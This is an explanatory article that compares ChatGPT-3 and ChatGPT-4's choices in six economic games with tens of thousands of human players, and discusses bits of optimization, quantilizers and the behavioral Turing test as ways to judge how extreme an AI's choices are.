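# Comparing Language Models' Choices in Economic Games with the Range of Human Choices

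## The games, the human players and the measurement question

Economic games are short decision problems with fixed rules and money payoffs. Economists use them to study how people share, cooperate and take risks. Researchers now give the same problems to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the models' choices with the range of human choices. In the simplest game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave this choice to ChatGPT-4 in 30 sessions, and the model gave away $50 every time. People who played the same game gave about $26 on average, but the amounts varied widely and many people gave nothing. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

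The human players came from MobLab, an online platform that instructors use to run economic games with their classes. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) also uses MobLab records. Its data include 119,147 choices that 78,657 people made between 2014 and 2026, with at most one choice per person in each game role. Most of these people were university students, and many played for no money.

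### Rules and self-interested choices

In *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, Camerer and Fehr call people "self-interested" if they do not care about others' outcomes. Each game has a choice that such a person would make. The amounts here are MobLab's.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides $100 between themselves and another player, who has no say. The self-interested choice is to give nothing.

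In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of the $100, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the proposer offers $30 and the responder accepts, the proposer gets $70 and the responder gets $30. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. MobLab asks responders to name the smallest offer they would accept. A self-interested responder names $1, because a dollar is better than nothing, and a proposer who expects such a responder offers $1.

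In the trust game, an investor with $100 decides how much to send to a banker. The amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much of the tripled sum to return. Suppose the investor sends $50 and the banker receives $150. If the banker returns $75, the investor finishes with $125 and the banker with $75. A self-interested banker returns nothing. An investor who foresees this sends nothing and keeps the $100, and they miss the extra $200 that a full investment would create.

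In the public goods game, four players each start with $20 and decide how much to put into a common project. A player who contributes *c*, when the group contributes *T* in total, earns 20 − *c* + 0.5*T*. Each dollar contributed pays 50 cents to every player, including the contributor, so the contributor loses 50 cents while the group receives $2. Each player ends with $40 if everyone contributes everything and $20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with $50 and the others with $30 each. In any single round, a self-interested player would contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

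The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Mei and colleagues used, mutual cooperation pays $400 each and mutual defection $300 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $700, and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whichever move the other player makes ($700 rather than $400, or $300 rather than nothing). The game runs for five rounds, but if both players are self-interested and know it, they will still defect in every round. Both will defect in round five, so cooperating in round four cannot win cooperation in return, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

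The bomb risk game has no second player. There are 100 boxes, and one of them, at random, contains a bomb. The player chooses a number *n* of boxes to open and earns *n* points, or zero if the bomb is in one of them. The chance of missing the bomb is 1 − *n*/100, so the expected payoff is

*n*(1 − *n*/100) = *n* − *n*²/100 = 25 − (*n* − 50)²/100.

The squared term is never negative, so the expected payoff peaks at 25 points, when the player opens 50 boxes. Opening 20 or 80 boxes yields 16 points on average. The peak is fairly flat, so opening 40 boxes instead of 50 lowers the expected payoff by only one point.

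### What people do, and how economists read it

People depart from the self-interested choice in all of these games, and by a lot in most of them. The figures in the table come from Jackson and colleagues.

| Choice | Self-interested choice (self-interested partner) | Human mean | Human median | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: gift out of $100 | $0 | $25.70 | $25 | 10,335 |
| Ultimatum: offer out of $100 | $1 | $44.10 | $49 | 5,291 |
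| Ultimatum: smallest acceptable offer | $1 | $34.90 | $40 | 5,291 |
| Trust: investment out of $100 | $0 | $42.00 | $30 | 16,830 |
| Trust: return out of $150 | $0 | $59.40 | $54.50 | 1,570 |
| Public goods: contribution out of $20 | $0 | $8.90 | $9 | 18,046 |
| Bomb risk: boxes opened out of 100 | 50 | 45.4 | 49 | 23,629 |

Their data have no prisoner's dilemma. In the sample of Mei and colleagues, 45.1% of people cooperated in the first round.

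Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, explain why economists take these departures seriously. In each of the games with a partner, the player whose motives are at issue has a simple, visible way to make the most money, so confusion is a poor explanation when people miss it in a systematic direction. Laboratory versions are also anonymous and one-shot, so players can't hope for a later reward or a better reputation. The remaining explanation is a social preference, meaning that the person's utility depends on somebody else's payoff as well as their own. The usual labels depend on who bears the cost. Economists call a dictator's gift altruism and a banker's return reciprocity. When a responder gives up $20 to stop the proposer from getting $80, they read it as a demand for fairness. They treat contributions to the public good and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as willingness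 to cooperate.

Some of these labels are more reliable than others. A generous ultimatum offer may reflect fairness or prudence, since the responder can reject it. In the dictator game, where the recipient has no veto, the average gift is about $18 lower, which gives a rough idea of how much each motive contributes. Investments in the trust game reflect both trust and willingness to take risks. When Jackson and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to play characters with different levels of a single trait, varying risk aversion reproduced the spread of human investments better than varying trust did.

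In the bomb risk game nobody else's payoff is at stake, so departures from maximizing expected points count as attitudes to risk. Crosetto and Filippin (2013) ran the game in a laboratory in Jena for *The “bomb” risk elicitation task* and paid 10 euro cents per box. In their main version, 269 participants took an average of 46.5 boxes; 52.1% took fewer than 50, 14.7% took exactly 50 and the rest took more. They model a person who values *x* points at *x* to the power *r*. That person's best choice is 100*r*/(1 + *r*) boxes, which is 50 if *r* is 1 and about 46 if *r* is 0.85, roughly the value that fits the average. On this account, somebody who takes 46 boxes is maximizing the expected value of *x* to the power *r* rather than expected points.

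There is a further complication in the column of self-interested choices, which assumes that the partner is self-interested too. Real partners mostly are not, and this can change what pays:

- In the data of Mei and colleagues, an ultimatum offer of $50 earned the proposer $45.98 on average, because about 92% of responders would accept it. Fewer than a fifth would accept $1, so that offer earns less than $20.
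- An investor who sends $50 and gets back the average $59.40 finishes with $109.40, which is better than investing nothing.
- In the five-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Constant defection earns $1,900 against such a partner. Cooperating for four rounds and defecting in the fifth earns $2,300.

A large offer in the ultimatum game is weak evidence of generosity, in a person or a model, because the proposer may be trying to avoid rejection. The dictator game is a better measure of generosity because the other player cannot affect the payoff.

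### Human choices as a yardstick

A language model's choices come from two stages of training. Developers first train a network on a large body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. For GPT-4, according to Mei and colleagues, human evaluators ranked sample answers and the training used those rankings. A chat-tuned model, such as ChatGPT, is one that post-training has made into a conversational assistant. Neither stage sets a payoff for dividing $100 with a stranger, and Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had tuned its models for these games. Researchers therefore have to infer a model's objective in the games from its choices.

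Decision theory distinguishes maximizers from satisficers. Both have an objective, a quantity that ranks the options from worse to better. A maximizer takes the highest-ranked option, while a satisficer accepts any option that meets some threshold, without looking for the best. If the objective is one's own payoff, a maximizer in the dictator game keeps all $100, and a satisficer content with $60 may give away anything from nothing to $40. A player who keeps everything could therefore be either type, so a single choice does not always distinguish them.

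The distinction matters in AI safety because of a worry about strong optimizers, systems that push outcomes very far up some ranking. Any objective people write down is likely to omit things they care about. A weak optimizer leaves most of those things alone, but a strong one will give them up for small gains on the objective and end at extremes that nobody asked for. In the public goods game, a toy version of this problem, a player that maximizes its own payoff contributes nothing, which leaves each of the other three players with $10 less than if it had contributed its full $20.

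To call a choice extreme, a researcher needs a reference distribution to compare it with, and human choices are an obvious candidate. Tens of thousands of people have already played these games, and a researcher can give a model the same instructions word for word. Most readers also have a feel for what it means to keep the whole $100 or split it evenly, which they would not have for a randomly generated policy. Most of what people do in these games is harmless, or at least of a kind that other people already live with, so one might hope that a model that stays within the usual human range has not pushed anything to a dangerous extreme. The human range is also wide enough to be informative, because Jackson and colleagues find that it includes both the self-interested equilibrium choice and the choice that maximizes the players' total payoff.

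In the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), Qiaozhu Mei gives another reason for using games. Chatbots learn to predict what people are likely to say, so it is no surprise that they sound human, but games let researchers look at their decisions. This reason is only partly convincing, because a chatbot's decision in these experiments is also a line of text, and no money changes hands. Still, dollar amounts are much easier to rank than conversations.

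How ChatGPT-4's $50 gift ranks against human choices depends on the objective, which the human data cannot determine. If the objective is one's own payoff, ChatGPT-4 did worse than the median person, who keeps $75. If it is equality, no choice could have been better. If it is the joint payoff, every gift ties, because the two players always share $100. Once researchers choose an objective, they can convert the share of people who do at least as well as the model into a number called bits of optimization.

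A moderate-looking choice also doesn't imply weak optimization. In the simplest model that Fehr and Charness present, a player who is ahead puts weight β on the other player's payoff and 1 − β on their own, so giving away one more dollar changes the player's utility by 2β − 1. The best gift is zero if β is below one half, but if β is above one half, the player gives at least until the two payoffs are equal. The player stops there if the weight on the other's payoff falls below one half once the player is behind. A person with β = 0 who keeps everything and a person with β = 0.6 who gives $50 can both be perfect maximizers. The same $50 could also come from a satisficer who is happy with any gift above $40, or from a language model whose post-training favored answers that sound fair.

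## How a rank among human choices becomes a measure of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed the usual way of turning a rank into an amount of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure needs an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and a way of weighing the possible outcomes, which in the simplest case just means counting them. One finds the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved and takes the negative base-2 logarithm. If *x* is the observed choice, *Y* is a random draw from the reference distribution and *u* is the objective, then

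bits(*x*) = −log₂ P(*u*(*Y*) ≥ *u*(*x*)).

A choice scores 1 bit if half of the reference choices match or beat it, and each further halving of that share adds 1 bit. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives the example of a one-in-a-million solution, which scores 19.9 bits.

Yudkowsky wanted the reference to describe what would happen without any optimization. Human players don't fit that description, since they have aims and many think before choosing. But he also discusses a similar case, in which people judge solutions by human standards. They give little credit for anything they find obvious, so they are measuring how improbable a solution would be for a person rather than for a random number generator. By that standard, keeping all the money in the dictator game would get little credit, because it is a very obvious solution.

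*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the measure using a default distribution, which is one's beliefs about the outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. If an action can lead to several outcomes, its score is the average of their bits. An ultimatum offer would need this averaging because the responder may reject it. The arithmetic is easier in the dictator game because the choice determines the outcome.

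### The dictator game, worked through

The calculation requires the share of people who gave particular amounts. Two of these shares can be derived from the behavioral Turing test that Mei and colleagues ran, which compares one choice by the model with one choice by a randomly drawn person. According to Mei, Xie and colleagues in *AI Behavioral Science*, the model wins if its choice is more common among people than the drawn person's choice, loses if it is less common, and ties if the two are equally common.

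ChatGPT-4 gave $50 every time, so only the human draw varied. Over 10,000 draws, the model won 45.6%, tied 20.6% and lost 33.9%. In practice, a tie means the person also gave $50, so about 20.6% of people did. A loss means the person gave an amount more common than $50. There can be only one such amount, because two would together account for more than 41.2% of people, and the model lost only 33.9% of draws. So about 33.9% of people gave that amount.

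That amount is almost certainly $0. Mei and colleagues don't state the most common gift, but they say that a significant portion of people gave nothing. Dictator experiments generally show a similar pattern, with about 36% of players giving nothing and about 17% giving half. The random draws add an error of roughly half a percentage point, enough to shift the scores reported below by a few hundredths of a bit.

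| Gift | Objective | Bits against human choices | Bits against 101 equally likely gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Own payoff | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| $50 | Own payoff | At most 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $0 | Equality | 0 | 0 |
| $50 | Equality | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Any | Joint payoff | 0 | 0 |

Giving nothing leaves a player with the most money, so the share doing at least as well is the 33.9% who gave nothing, and log₂(1/0.339) is 1.6. For equality, the share is the 20.6% who split evenly, and log₂(1/0.206) is 2.3. The entry for ChatGPT-4 is "at most 0.5" because at least 70% of people do at least as well for themselves as it did, since half give $25 or less and another fifth give exactly $50.

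The last column replaces people with a random draw from the whole-dollar gifts between $0 and $100. Giving nothing is then one option in 101 and scores 6.7 bits. The player's behavior is the same in both columns, so the extra five bits come entirely from the change in reference. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. The commenter's example is getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so any account of how much optimization it took must specify the starting point.

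### Ceilings

A player that perfectly maximizes its own payoff can score at most 1.6 bits in this game. In general, the highest possible score is the negative logarithm of the share of people who choose the best option, so a perfect maximizer scores lower when more people choose that option.

The prisoner's dilemma leaves even less room for high scores. In the first round 54.9% of people defected, so defection scores 0.9 bits for own payoff. The other 45.1% cooperated, which raises the joint payoff by $100 whatever the partner does, so cooperation scores 1.1 bits on that objective. Neither action can exceed 1.2 bits on any objective. A model that defects because it has worked through the whole game gets the same 0.9 bits for own payoff as one that defects because it always picks the second option on the list.

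ChatGPT-4 also offered $50 every time as the proposer in the ultimatum game, where 33.9% of people made the same offer and no one made a more equal one. Because an equal split is the most common human offer there, the model scores 1.6 bits for equality, compared with 2.3 in the other game, even though it made the same choice in both. In the bomb risk game, 14.7% of Crosetto and Filippin's participants in Jena took exactly 50 boxes, so a perfect maximizer of expected points would have scored 2.8 bits among them.

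Sample size also limits the measure. The smallest nonzero share in a sample of *N* people is 1/*N*, so the sample cannot resolve more than about log₂ *N* bits. That is 13.3 bits for the 10,335 dictators in the MobLab data and 10.6 for the 1,570 bankers. If a model makes a better choice than anyone in the sample, the formula gives infinity, but the data only support a lower bound. With 95% confidence, the true share is below about 3/*N*, which for the dictators means at least 11.7 bits. A sample of this size therefore could not be used to distinguish a one-in-a-million choice from a one-in-a-billion choice.

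Combining several games would raise the ceiling, but the bits add up fully only if the choices are independent. If giving nothing (1.6 bits) and defecting (0.9 bits) were unrelated among people, doing both would score 2.4 bits, the sum of the unrounded scores. If everyone who gives nothing also defects, the combined score stays at 1.6. The calculation also needs people who played all the games, and fewer people have done that. Jackson and colleagues have 1,734 people who played at least five roles, which caps any combined score at 10.8 bits.

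### Choosing the objective after seeing the choice

A researcher who sees a model give $50 and then decides that its objective must be equality guarantees the model the best possible score. A researcher could do this with any gift. If 1% of people give $37, a player who gives $37 scores 6.6 bits on the objective "come as close to $37 as possible", far more than anyone can score for own payoff or equality. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says it "gets a bit circular" to define a utility function from a system's typical behavior and then measure the system's optimization against that function.

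Yudkowsky's answer is to subtract the evidence used to work out what the mind wants and count only the remainder as evidence of an optimizer. Specifying one target out of 101 possible gifts takes 6.7 bits, so the $37 theory ends up slightly below zero. If the only candidates are own payoff, joint payoff and equality, specifying one takes log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits. That leaves about 0.7 bits for the $50 gift and nothing for the $0 gift. These rough numbers suggest that one dictator choice is hardly enough to support any theory of what the dictator wants.

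The 30 sessions in which ChatGPT-4 gave $50 shouldn't be counted as 30 independent choices, because a chatbot is "just one subject", as Mei and colleagues note in their slides. Thirty randomly drawn people would all give $50 with a probability of 0.206 to the power 30, which is 68 bits, but one person asked 30 times might well repeat the same answer. The human data contain roughly one choice per person, so they don't show how often that happens.

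### Rarity and value

Bits measure how rare a result is, and a rare result may be barely better than a common one. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that an AI could find a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and that such an AI is not one to fear. On a smaller scale, opening 49 boxes instead of 50 in the bomb risk game lowers the expected score by only a hundredth of a point, yet it ranks below everyone who opened exactly 50. According to a reply in the same discussion, this is a merit of the measure, because if enormous effort barely improves the result, the problem had little room for improvement.

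*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that takes the size of the gain into account. One candidate replaces the share of outcomes with a share of utility. It measures everyone's utility relative to the worst possible outcome, then calculates the fraction of the total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the dictator game, people keep about $74 on average, of which about $34 (0.339 × $100) comes from those who keep everything. That is 46% of the total, so giving nothing scores 1.1 bits. But the score depends on the worst possible outcome, even if that outcome never happens. Adding an imaginary option in which the dictator loses a million dollars raises the score for giving nothing back to 1.6 bits, even though nobody's choice has changed.

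Another candidate, from John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities proportional to 2 to the power of the utility. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utilities. Keeping $100 instead of $50 is worth 50 bits if utility is in dollars and 5,000 bits if it is in cents. The choice of unit should not matter. The post ends without settling on a measure.

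None of these versions measures effort. A commenter on the same post imagines two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing the first scores enormously more, although both are equally easy to press. The same is true of the dictator game, where writing "$0" takes a language model about as much work as writing "$50". A score in that game reflects which option the model chose, and is very little evidence of how good the model is at finding options.

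### Quantilizers: sampling from the top of the human range

Ranking actions within a human distribution has also led to a proposed design for safer AI, called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the design, which is by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow there. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as one weighted by how likely a person is to take each action. It sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top slice, say the top 10%. MIRI presents this as a formal kind of satisficing, in which the agent aims for a good action without searching for the most extreme one.

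A quantilizer is attractive because it limits expected costs that its objective leaves out. If it draws from the top fraction *q* of the base, it makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times the base's, provided costs are never negative. This factor is 10 when *q* = 0.1 and 100 when *q* = 0.01. If the base has no ties, the score in bits of every choice is at least the base-2 logarithm of this factor, which is about 3.3 bits when *q* = 0.1.

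With human dictators as the base and own payoff as the objective, everyone in the top 10% gave nothing. The quantilizer therefore always gives nothing, exactly like a maximizer, and so does any quantilizer that samples from the top third or less. One that samples from the top half gives nothing about two times in three and otherwise gives at most about $25. The guarantee still holds, and the result here is better than the guarantee requires. Even if *q* is 0.01, recipients get nothing only about three times as often as they do with human dictators, because a third of people already give nothing.

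A low score does not show that a model is fairly safe. The guarantee depends on spreading choices across the slice in proportion to how often people make them, and a model that always makes the same choice does not do this. ChatGPT-4's choice of $50 scores at most half a bit for own payoff, but the model makes that choice about five times as often as people do. If it always gave the hypothetical $37, its own-payoff score would still be below 1 bit, but its choice would be 100 times as common as among people. An unusual split does no harm in a dictator game, but in a setting where a rare action in the middle of the ranking had a terrible side effect, a model could always take that action and still have a low score.

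Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the factors multiply. Sampling from the top half in each of five rounds can make a particular sequence of moves 32 times as likely as in the base. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and their performance depends heavily on the choice of base. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a discussion in the research group Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem.

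### Tail shares and likelihood ratios

Yudkowsky presents bits as evidence. They measure how surprising a result would be if there were no optimizer, so a high score should raise one's belief that there is one. A commenter under the post objected that this repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is also a tail share, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one under a single hypothesis. Belief should depend on how probable the actual result is under that hypothesis compared with its probability under the rival. If any optimizer would be sure to reach at least 100 bits, the commenter notes, then a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter allows that the measure works if one assumes that an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits.

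The objection holds in the dictator game. If few people give exactly $1, a dictator who gives $1 scores only slightly below 1.6 bits for own payoff, almost the same as one who gives nothing. But a strict maximizer of own payoff would never give $1, so the gift rules out that the dictator is one. Such a maximizer is about three times as likely as a random person to give $0 (1 against 0.339). The ratio and the tail share agree here only because $0 is at the top of the ranking.

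The ratio also gives information about satisficers that the tail share leaves out. Suppose a satisficer who wants at least $60 is equally likely to pick any of the 41 whole-dollar gifts from $0 to $40. It gives nothing only once in 41 times, so a $0 gift favors a random person over this satisficer by about 14 to 1, and favors the maximizer over it by 41 to 1. Calculating these ratios requires every hypothesis to assign a probability to each choice. The definition of a satisficer doesn't provide these probabilities, so the equal ones used here are an assumption made for the example. One way to get them is to fit a choice precision, which measures how sharply choices favor better options.

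Mei and colleagues mention a similar alternative to their own test, in which the judge also knows how the AI behaves. In the original test, ChatGPT-4 beats the random person in the dictator game more often than it loses. But a judge who knows that ChatGPT-4 always gives $50 can identify it with certainty whenever the person gives a different amount, which happens 79% of the time, and has to guess only when the person also gives $50.

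### Distance from people

Other studies compare whole distributions. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare chatbots with people. This distance is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times how far it moves along the line from $0 to $100. A smaller distance means more similar behavior.

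When a player always makes the same choice, the distance is the average gap between that choice and the human choices. For a player who always gives $0, it is the average human gift, $25.68. For one who always gives $50, it is somewhat more than $24.32, because a few people give over half. The most selfish dictator and one who splits equally are about equally far from people, in opposite directions. The distance has no sign and doesn't depend on any objective, so a large value can't count as strong optimization.

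The distance also mixes up where choices lie with how much they vary. The constant gift closest to the human distribution is the median, $25. Yet the third of people who give $0 and the fifth who give $50 are each $25 away from it, which makes the distance at least $13.60. A model that always gives the median can therefore look rather unlike people simply because its answers don't vary.

### What a maximizer, a satisficer and a norm-follower would do

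In the dictator game, someone who maximizes their own payoff gives $0, someone who maximizes equality gives $50, and someone who maximizes joint payoff may give any amount. The satisficer who wants at least $60 gives no more than $40. Someone who follows a fixed norm of equal division also gives $50, but does so because it is the rule, without comparing it with other amounts.

There are softer norm-followers too. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory in which a dictator pays a psychological cost for departing from the equal split. The cost grows with the size of the departure and with the dictator's propensity to follow rules. Suppose, for illustration, that it is *k* times the square of the departure. A dictator who gives *g* then has a utility of

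100 − *g* − *k*(50 − *g*)²,

and the best gift is 50 − 1/(2*k*), or zero if that is negative. With *k* = 0.02 the dictator gives $25, right at the human median, and is a perfect maximizer of this mixed objective. A very large *k* produces a gift so close to $50 that nobody could distinguish it from blind rule-following. Jackson and colleagues attach a related warning to their own fitted models: a good fit does not by itself establish people's underlying motivations.

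Rank is therefore consistent with most of the candidates. A $50 gift fits the equality maximizer, the joint-payoff maximizer, the norm-follower and a satisficer content with $50. Low variance doesn't narrow the list much. An equality maximizer repeats its choice because there is one best answer, a norm-follower because there is one rule, and a satisficer may do so because it always considers the options in the same order and stops at the first acceptable one. But a joint-payoff maximizer could give a different amount every time without making a mistake. Yudkowsky has an example that fits ChatGPT-4 rather well. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to say that it wants to come up heads. Describing a system as an optimizer becomes useful when one can disturb it and it still reaches the same kind of result by a different route.

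One such disturbance in the dictator game would be to triple every dollar given away. The own-payoff maximizer still gives $0. The equality maximizer now gives $25, which leaves both players with $75, and the joint-payoff maximizer gives all $100. The satisficer's range stays at $0 to $40, and a player who follows the rule "give half" still gives $50.

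## ChatGPT compared with 88,595 human players

ChatGPT-4 made its $50 gift in a larger experiment by Mei and colleagues, who had two versions of ChatGPT play every role in all six games and compared their choices with those of 88,595 people. Later studies have reused the games, the human data and the test of how human a choice looks.

### Two models and a classroom platform

ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4 are the paper's names for the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers queried both models through OpenAI's programming interface with the default settings, including a standing instruction that the model is a helpful assistant. Each session started afresh, so a model had no access to its answers from earlier sessions. It received the instructions for a game with fictitious payoffs and had to give one concrete choice in brackets. The researchers ran 30 sessions per role by default,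 but collected 80 valid answers for the bomb risk game and 90 for the prisoner's dilemma.

The people had played on MobLab between 2015 and 2023, in 59 countries. Most were college or high school students.

The models also took a 50-item personality test. ChatGPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than only 32.4% of people, which is surprising given how generous it was in the games.

### Choices game by game

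The table gives average choices. Those for the trust and public goods games follow from the payoffs that the authors report.

| Choice | People | ChatGPT-3 | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: gift out of $100 | $25.70 | $35.20 | $50.00 |
| Trust: investment out of $100 | $43.70 | $36.30 | $46.10 |
| Trust: return out of $150 | $59.20 | $112.50 | $89.20 |
| Public goods: contribution out of $20 | $9.00 | $11.20 | $10.30 |
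| Prisoner's dilemma: first-round cooperation | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |

ChatGPT-4 always split the money equally, while ChatGPT-3 most often gave $30 as dictator and offered $40 as proposer in the ultimatum game. Like people, ChatGPT-3 gave more when the other player could refuse. Changes to the prompt also affected its choices more. Asking it to explain its choice raised its average gift as dictator from $35 to $46. ChatGPT-4 still gave $50 when it was asked to explain its choice, told that a host was watching the game, or assigned an occupation.

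ChatGPT-4 was much less consistent as the responder in the ultimatum game. The minimum offer it would accept was most often $1, the self-interested choice, with a second, smaller peak at $50, an equal split. An average would fall between the peaks and represent neither. The occupation named in the prompt could change the answer. The model mostly accepted $1 as a mathematician and mostly demanded $50 as a legislator. After it had played the proposer in the same session, its median minimum was $15.

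In the trust game, ChatGPT-4 usually invested $50 and never more, whereas people tended towards the extremes and a sizable group invested everything. As banker, it either repaid the investment plus half the profit ($100 of the $150 produced by a $50 investment) or returned half of everything ($75). The first rule was more common when the investment was $50, and the second when it was $100. The paid web version of ChatGPT most often invested only $10, but otherwise behaved much like ChatGPT-4. In the public goods game, both models most often contributed $10, half of what they had.

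The largest gap between ChatGPT-4 and people is in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs a player $300 whatever the partner does, and it brings the partner $400. Against randomly drawn people, ChatGPT-4 would earn $205 in the first round, while the average person earns $345. In five-round games, whenever ChatGPT-4 started by cooperating, it switched to defection after the partner defected. But in the third round it cooperated in 25 of 30 sessions, even though the partner had kept defecting. A player who cares only about its own payoff always defects in the last round, but ChatGPT-4 cooperated then in 25 of 30 sessions when the partner had cooperated in rounds three and four.

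In the bomb risk game, both models most often opened 50 boxes, which maximizes expected points. Fifty is also the most common human choice, so the models could equally have calculated the best answer or repeated the usual one. ChatGPT-4's other answers are evidence against careful calculation. In about 14% of sessions it opened 99 boxes, which earns 0.99 points on average, the same as opening one. Over all its sessions, ChatGPT-4 would average 21.4 points out of a possible 25. When ChatGPT-3 didn't open 50 boxes, it opened fewer, and it would average 21.3 points.

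The models also played several rounds, with a new bomb each time. ChatGPT-3's most common choice fell from 50 boxes to 25 after one explosion and to 10 after a second. The rounds are independent, so a player maximizing expected points would have stayed at 50. ChatGPT-4 mostly stayed at 50, although its answers became more varied.

### The behavioral Turing test

A model wins the behavioral Turing test when its choice is more common among people than a randomly drawn person's choice. Mei and colleagues estimated the win rates from random draws. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, write the win rate as an exact formula. If *p*ₖ is the share of people who choose option *k*, and *q*ₖ is the share of the model's answers on that option, then

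*W* = Σₖ Σₗ *q*ₖ *p*ₗ · 1[*p*ₖ > *p*ₗ].

The last term is 1 when the model wins and 0 otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, people defect more often than they cooperate, so ChatGPT-4 wins only if it defects and the person cooperates. The probability of this is 0.083 × 0.451, or 3.8%. It loses if it cooperates and the person defects, which has a probability of 0.917 × 0.549, or 50.3%.

| ChatGPT-4's role | Wins | Ties | Losses |
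|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| Ultimatum: proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| Ultimatum: responder | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% |
| Trust: investor | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| Trust: banker | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Public goods | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% |
| Bomb risk | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |

When two people face each other, each wins 39.5% of the time on average. By this standard, ChatGPT-4's choices look more human than those of real people. ChatGPT-3's do not, since it wins 30.0% of the time and loses 45.3%.

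This surprising result follows from the way the test works. Suppose a share *m* of people make the most common choice, the mode. A player who always makes that choice ties with probability *m*, wins otherwise and never loses. Real people sometimes make unusual choices, which lose to more common ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperated exactly as often as people do would win 24.8% of the time and lose just as often. A model that always defected would win 45.1% of the time and never lose, although it would be a much worse copy of human behavior.

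A high win rate doesn't show that a player has any particular objective either. The unbeatable player in this test offers half in the ultimatum game, opens 50 boxes and defects in the prisoner's dilemma. As dictator it almost certainly keeps everything, since $0 is the likely mode, and it would beat ChatGPT-4's equal split. The test also ignores how close two choices are. Offers of $49 and $50 are nearly the same, but if fewer people choose $49, it loses to $50 just as an offer of $3 would.

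The Santa Fe Institute, where one of the authors is on the external faculty, reported that GPT-4 was "statistically indistinguishable from humans". That is a fair description of a test that compares single choices and whose judge knows only how people behave. Mei and colleagues note that if the judge also knew how the model behaves, a model that always makes the most common human choice would always lose. For instance, ChatGPT-4 is about three times as likely as a random person to offer $50 in the ultimatum game (a probability of 1 against 0.339). The authors leave this version of the test aside because Turing's interrogator did not know how the machine behaves.

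Saxena and colleagues also found that a model can be better at matching the most common human choice without being better at matching the whole distribution. They replayed five of the games with language models and with decision models, a newer kind of system that assigns a probability to each option on a list. The language models did better on the Turing test, but the leading decision models had a significantly smaller Wasserstein distance from the human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons.

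### The fitted weight on own payoff

Mei and colleagues also looked for an objective that would explain the choices. They assume that a player values an outcome at

*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff.

A player with *b* = 1 cares only about its own payoff, and one with *b* = 0 cares only about the partner's. At *b* = 0.5, the player maximizes the sum. For each value of *b*, the authors calculate the average value of each choice against a random human partner. The error is the square of the proportion by which the player's actual choice falls short of the best one. For example, if *b* = 1, a dictator who gives $50 gets half of the best possible value, so the error is 0.5², or 0.25. The fitted *b* is the one with the smallest average error.

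Across the games, the best-fitting value of *b* is 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. This gap is weak evidence of a difference, because the error hardly changes between the two values. For people, the error is 0.05 at *b* = 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.6, and for each chatbot it is the same at both to two decimal places.

Part of the fit at 0.5 is also automatic. At *b* = 0.5, every gift in the dictator game scores the same, so no gift can be an error. The same is true of the banker's choice in the trust game and of contributions in the public goods game, where each dollar contributed costs the player 50 cents and gives each of the other players 50 cents. In these three roles, people and both chatbots have zero error at *b* = 0.5, as would a player who chose at random.

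The investor role in the trust game is a much better test, because each dollar invested adds $2 to the joint payoff. A player with *b* = 0.5 would invest all $100, for a joint payoff of $300. ChatGPT-4 never invested more than $50, and its joint payoff averaged $192, slightly above the human average of $187 but far below the maximum. Its choices fit *b* = 0.5 worse in this role than in any other.

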